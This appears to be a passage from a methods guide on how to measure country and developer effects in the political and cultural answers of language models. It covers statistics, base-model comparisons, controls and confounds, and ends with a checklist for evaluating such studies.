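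$$\pm\, t_{2k-2}\times .08\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

where $t_{2k-2}$ is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which is larger for small samples.

| Developers per region | Multiplier | Margin | Interval around .10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | ±.34 | −.24 to .44 |
| 3 | 2.78 | ±.18 | −.08 to .28 |
| 4 | 2.45 | ±.14 | −.04 to .24 |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±.075 | .025 to .175 |

With four developers per region, an effect of .10 is compatible with no difference at all. With ten, the whole interval lies above zero.

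Collecting more replies would hardly help the smaller study. If each reply either favours the government or does not, the standard deviation of a single reply is at most .5. Four developers per region with 100 replies each would give a standard error of about .067. Collecting 10,000 replies from each would lower it only to .057. Doubling the number of developers to eight, with 100 replies each, would lower it to .047 and require only a small fraction as many questions.

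Some studies include more than one model from the same company, as Amayuelas and colleagues did with Cohere and Mistral. A simple solution is to average the results from each developer's models before comparing countries.

Variation between developers affects estimates of the language effect less than estimates of country differences. Each developer's models answer in both languages, so a developer whose scores are high in both does not distort the difference between the languages. Even a small panel can therefore provide a useful estimate of the language effect, although its estimates of country differences remain imprecise.

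### When a country has only two or three developers

A researcher who studies Russia cannot find ten companies that train large models from scratch. Sber and Yandex are the main candidates.

It is best to report each company's results separately and name the company in the conclusion. A researcher can say that Sber's and Yandex's current models both refuse certain questions without accounting for untested companies, but has to account for them when claiming that Russian developers in general would produce such models, because another company might have done something different.

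Adding developers to the comparison group also helps. With two Russian and ten American developers, and the same standard deviation of .08, the margin is

$$\pm\,2.23\times .08\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{10}}\approx\pm .14$$

This is about as precise as having four developers on each side. Adding more American developers would help only up to a point, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about ±.11. The calculation assumes that Russian developers differ from one another about as much as American ones do, and two companies are too few to check this.

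Ranking the developers gives a simpler test. If the country made no difference, the two Russian developers would be equally likely to occupy any two of the 12 places. There are 66 pairs of places, so the chance that they take the top two or the bottom two is 2 in 66, or about 3 per cent. With only four American developers, the chance would be 2 in 15, or 13 per cent, which is too high for such a result to be convincing.

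Besides these comparisons between countries, researchers can compare each model's responses in different languages, or compare the model with the one its developer started from.

### Comparing a regional model with its own base model

To find out what a developer changed in someone else's model, a researcher asks the regional model and its base the same questions. Both have the same original pre-training and usually the same size, so differences in their answers come from what the second developer did, including its choice of text, annotators and training method.

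Kamińska and Klynina's study shows how surprising the results can be. These are the average percentages that each model gave to the internationally recognised account when asked in Russian for a structured analysis:

| Model | Average | Difference from Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (base model) | 70 | – |
| Saiga, for Russian | 78 | +8 |
| MamayLM, for Ukrainian | 77.5 | +7.5 |
| Lapa, for Ukrainian | 50.5 | −19.5 |

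The Russian-oriented model moved away from the Kremlin's account, and the two models for Ukrainian users moved in opposite directions. The community a model is adapted for therefore does not reliably predict its answers. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training included little political argument or Russian text, but they had no access to evidence to confirm this.

With one Russian-oriented model, one base model and ten subjects, the study is too small to show what Russian or Ukrainian adaptation usually does. The researchers asked each question five times with randomness switched off and got identical percentages, so the repetitions added no information about how the models handle other questions.

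The results also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked short, conversational questions in Russian, MamayLM averaged 6.5 points below Gemma instead of 7.5 above it. One of Gemma's answers described the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian identity as significantly stronger but gave that account only 35 per cent, which looks like a mistake. Comparisons with a base model should use several prompt formats, and researchers should read a sample of the answers behind the numbers.

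Further training can apparently change a model's political answers as a side effect, so even a reliable difference from the base model does not show that the training was political. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. Both versions supported gun rights and abortion more than the base model did, and were somewhat less coherent.

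For this reason, a good comparison includes a control, which is a copy of the base model trained on a similar amount of other text. Waight and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2 on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They also trained two controls, one on other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates, and one on ordinary Chinese web text.

All three copies gave more favourable answers about China than the original model did, but the effect was strongest for the copy trained on scripted news. After training on 64,000 documents, that copy called China a democracy, while the copy trained on web text still called it an autocracy, as the original did. If the researchers had compared only the scripted-news copy with the original, they would have attributed some of the effect of Chinese text in general to government scripts.

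Many evaluators lack the expertise and hardware to train a control. They can instead test several models that different teams made from the same base. If the models all differ from the base in the same way, the cause is less likely to be the culture any one of them was adapted for.

Some teams start from a model that has only been pre-trained, and others from the original developer's finished chat model. In the first case, comparing the team's model with the original chat model mixes the effects of two companies' post-training. If the model card does not give the starting version, researchers can test both versions where they are available.

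Adaptation can also change a model's abilities. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) compares models adapted to Japanese with their base models. All but one improved on tests of Japanese culture, but some did worse on general tests in Japanese. A change in an adapted model's answers about values could therefore partly reflect better knowledge of the country or a weaker grasp of the questions. The undisputed questions used to check comprehension across languages are useful here too.

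A regional model's distance from its intended users is hard to interpret without a comparison to its base model. AceGPT's apparent distance from Arab populations in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* does not show whether training on Arabic text moved it closer to them, further away or not at all. Finding out would require asking its base model, Llama 2, the same questions.

### Size, date and training on other models' output

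Regional models are often smaller than the American models in the same study. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses questions about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco to compare Jais 2 with four models available as online services. It makes the same comparison for YandexGPT 5 Lite with questions about Russia, and for Airavata, a Hindi model, with questions about India. The regional models did not consistently do better on their home populations. But Jais 2 and YandexGPT 5 Lite had only 8 billion parameters, so their size may explain this result more than their Arab or Russian origin does.

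A researcher can estimate the effect of model size by testing a small and a large model from one family, such as Qwen. If their scores differ as much as the Russian and American averages do, the gap between countries could easily be due to size. Comparing a regional model with its own base model usually avoids this problem.

Differences in age are harder to remove. Pan and Xu handled them reasonably well, since each of their Chinese models has an American counterpart from the same year. A base model and its adaptation always differ in age, because the adaptation comes later. The newer model's training data may cover an election or a war that the older model's data doesn't, so a different answer could simply reflect newer information. Questions about events well before both models' training ended are less likely to have this problem.

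The hardest influence to detect is training on another model's output, which passed DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions on to versions of Llama and Qwen. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied those restrictions in *R1dacted*, using about 10,030 English prompts that three American models treated as safe but that R1 either refused or gave a standard pro-government answer. Only 2.7 per cent of R1's replies to these prompts were refusals, so counting refusals alone would miss nearly all of the restriction.

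American models can also influence Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer trains its model on answers from GPT, the model may resemble American ones, which would make the developer's influence look smaller than it otherwise would.

Comparing a model with its base model does not remove the influence of text borrowed from another developer's model, because that text is part of what the second developer added. Technical reports sometimes mention "distillation" or "synthetic data", which are signs that a developer used another model's output. Many closed models are released without this information, and researchers can then report that two developers' models give similar answers but not that the developers arrived at them independently.

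### A checklist for judging a finished study

A reader can check most of these points from the methods section and the published data:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the study name each model's developer, exact version and base model? | Nobody can tell how many independent cases it contains. |
| Does each country have several developers? | The conclusion should name the companies, not the country. |
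| Did every model answer in the same languages? | The gap between countries may include a language effect. |
| Does the study give separate scores for each group in each language? | The averages may hide a gap that appears in only one language. |
| Did speakers of each language check the translations? | Differences in wording may look like differences in values. |
| Are the models similar in size and age? | A weaker or older model may look culturally different. |
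| Does the uncertainty reflect the number of developers, and not only the number of replies? | The margin of error is probably too small. |
| Does the study report refusals separately? | The remaining answers may misrepresent the model. |
| Do the results survive reworded questions and reordered options? | The difference may come from the format. |
| If the study claims that a model matches a population, does it use that population's own answers? | It has compared models with each other, or with a stereotype. |
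| Did the researchers test the product that the conclusion describes? | Results from downloaded weights may not apply to the app. |
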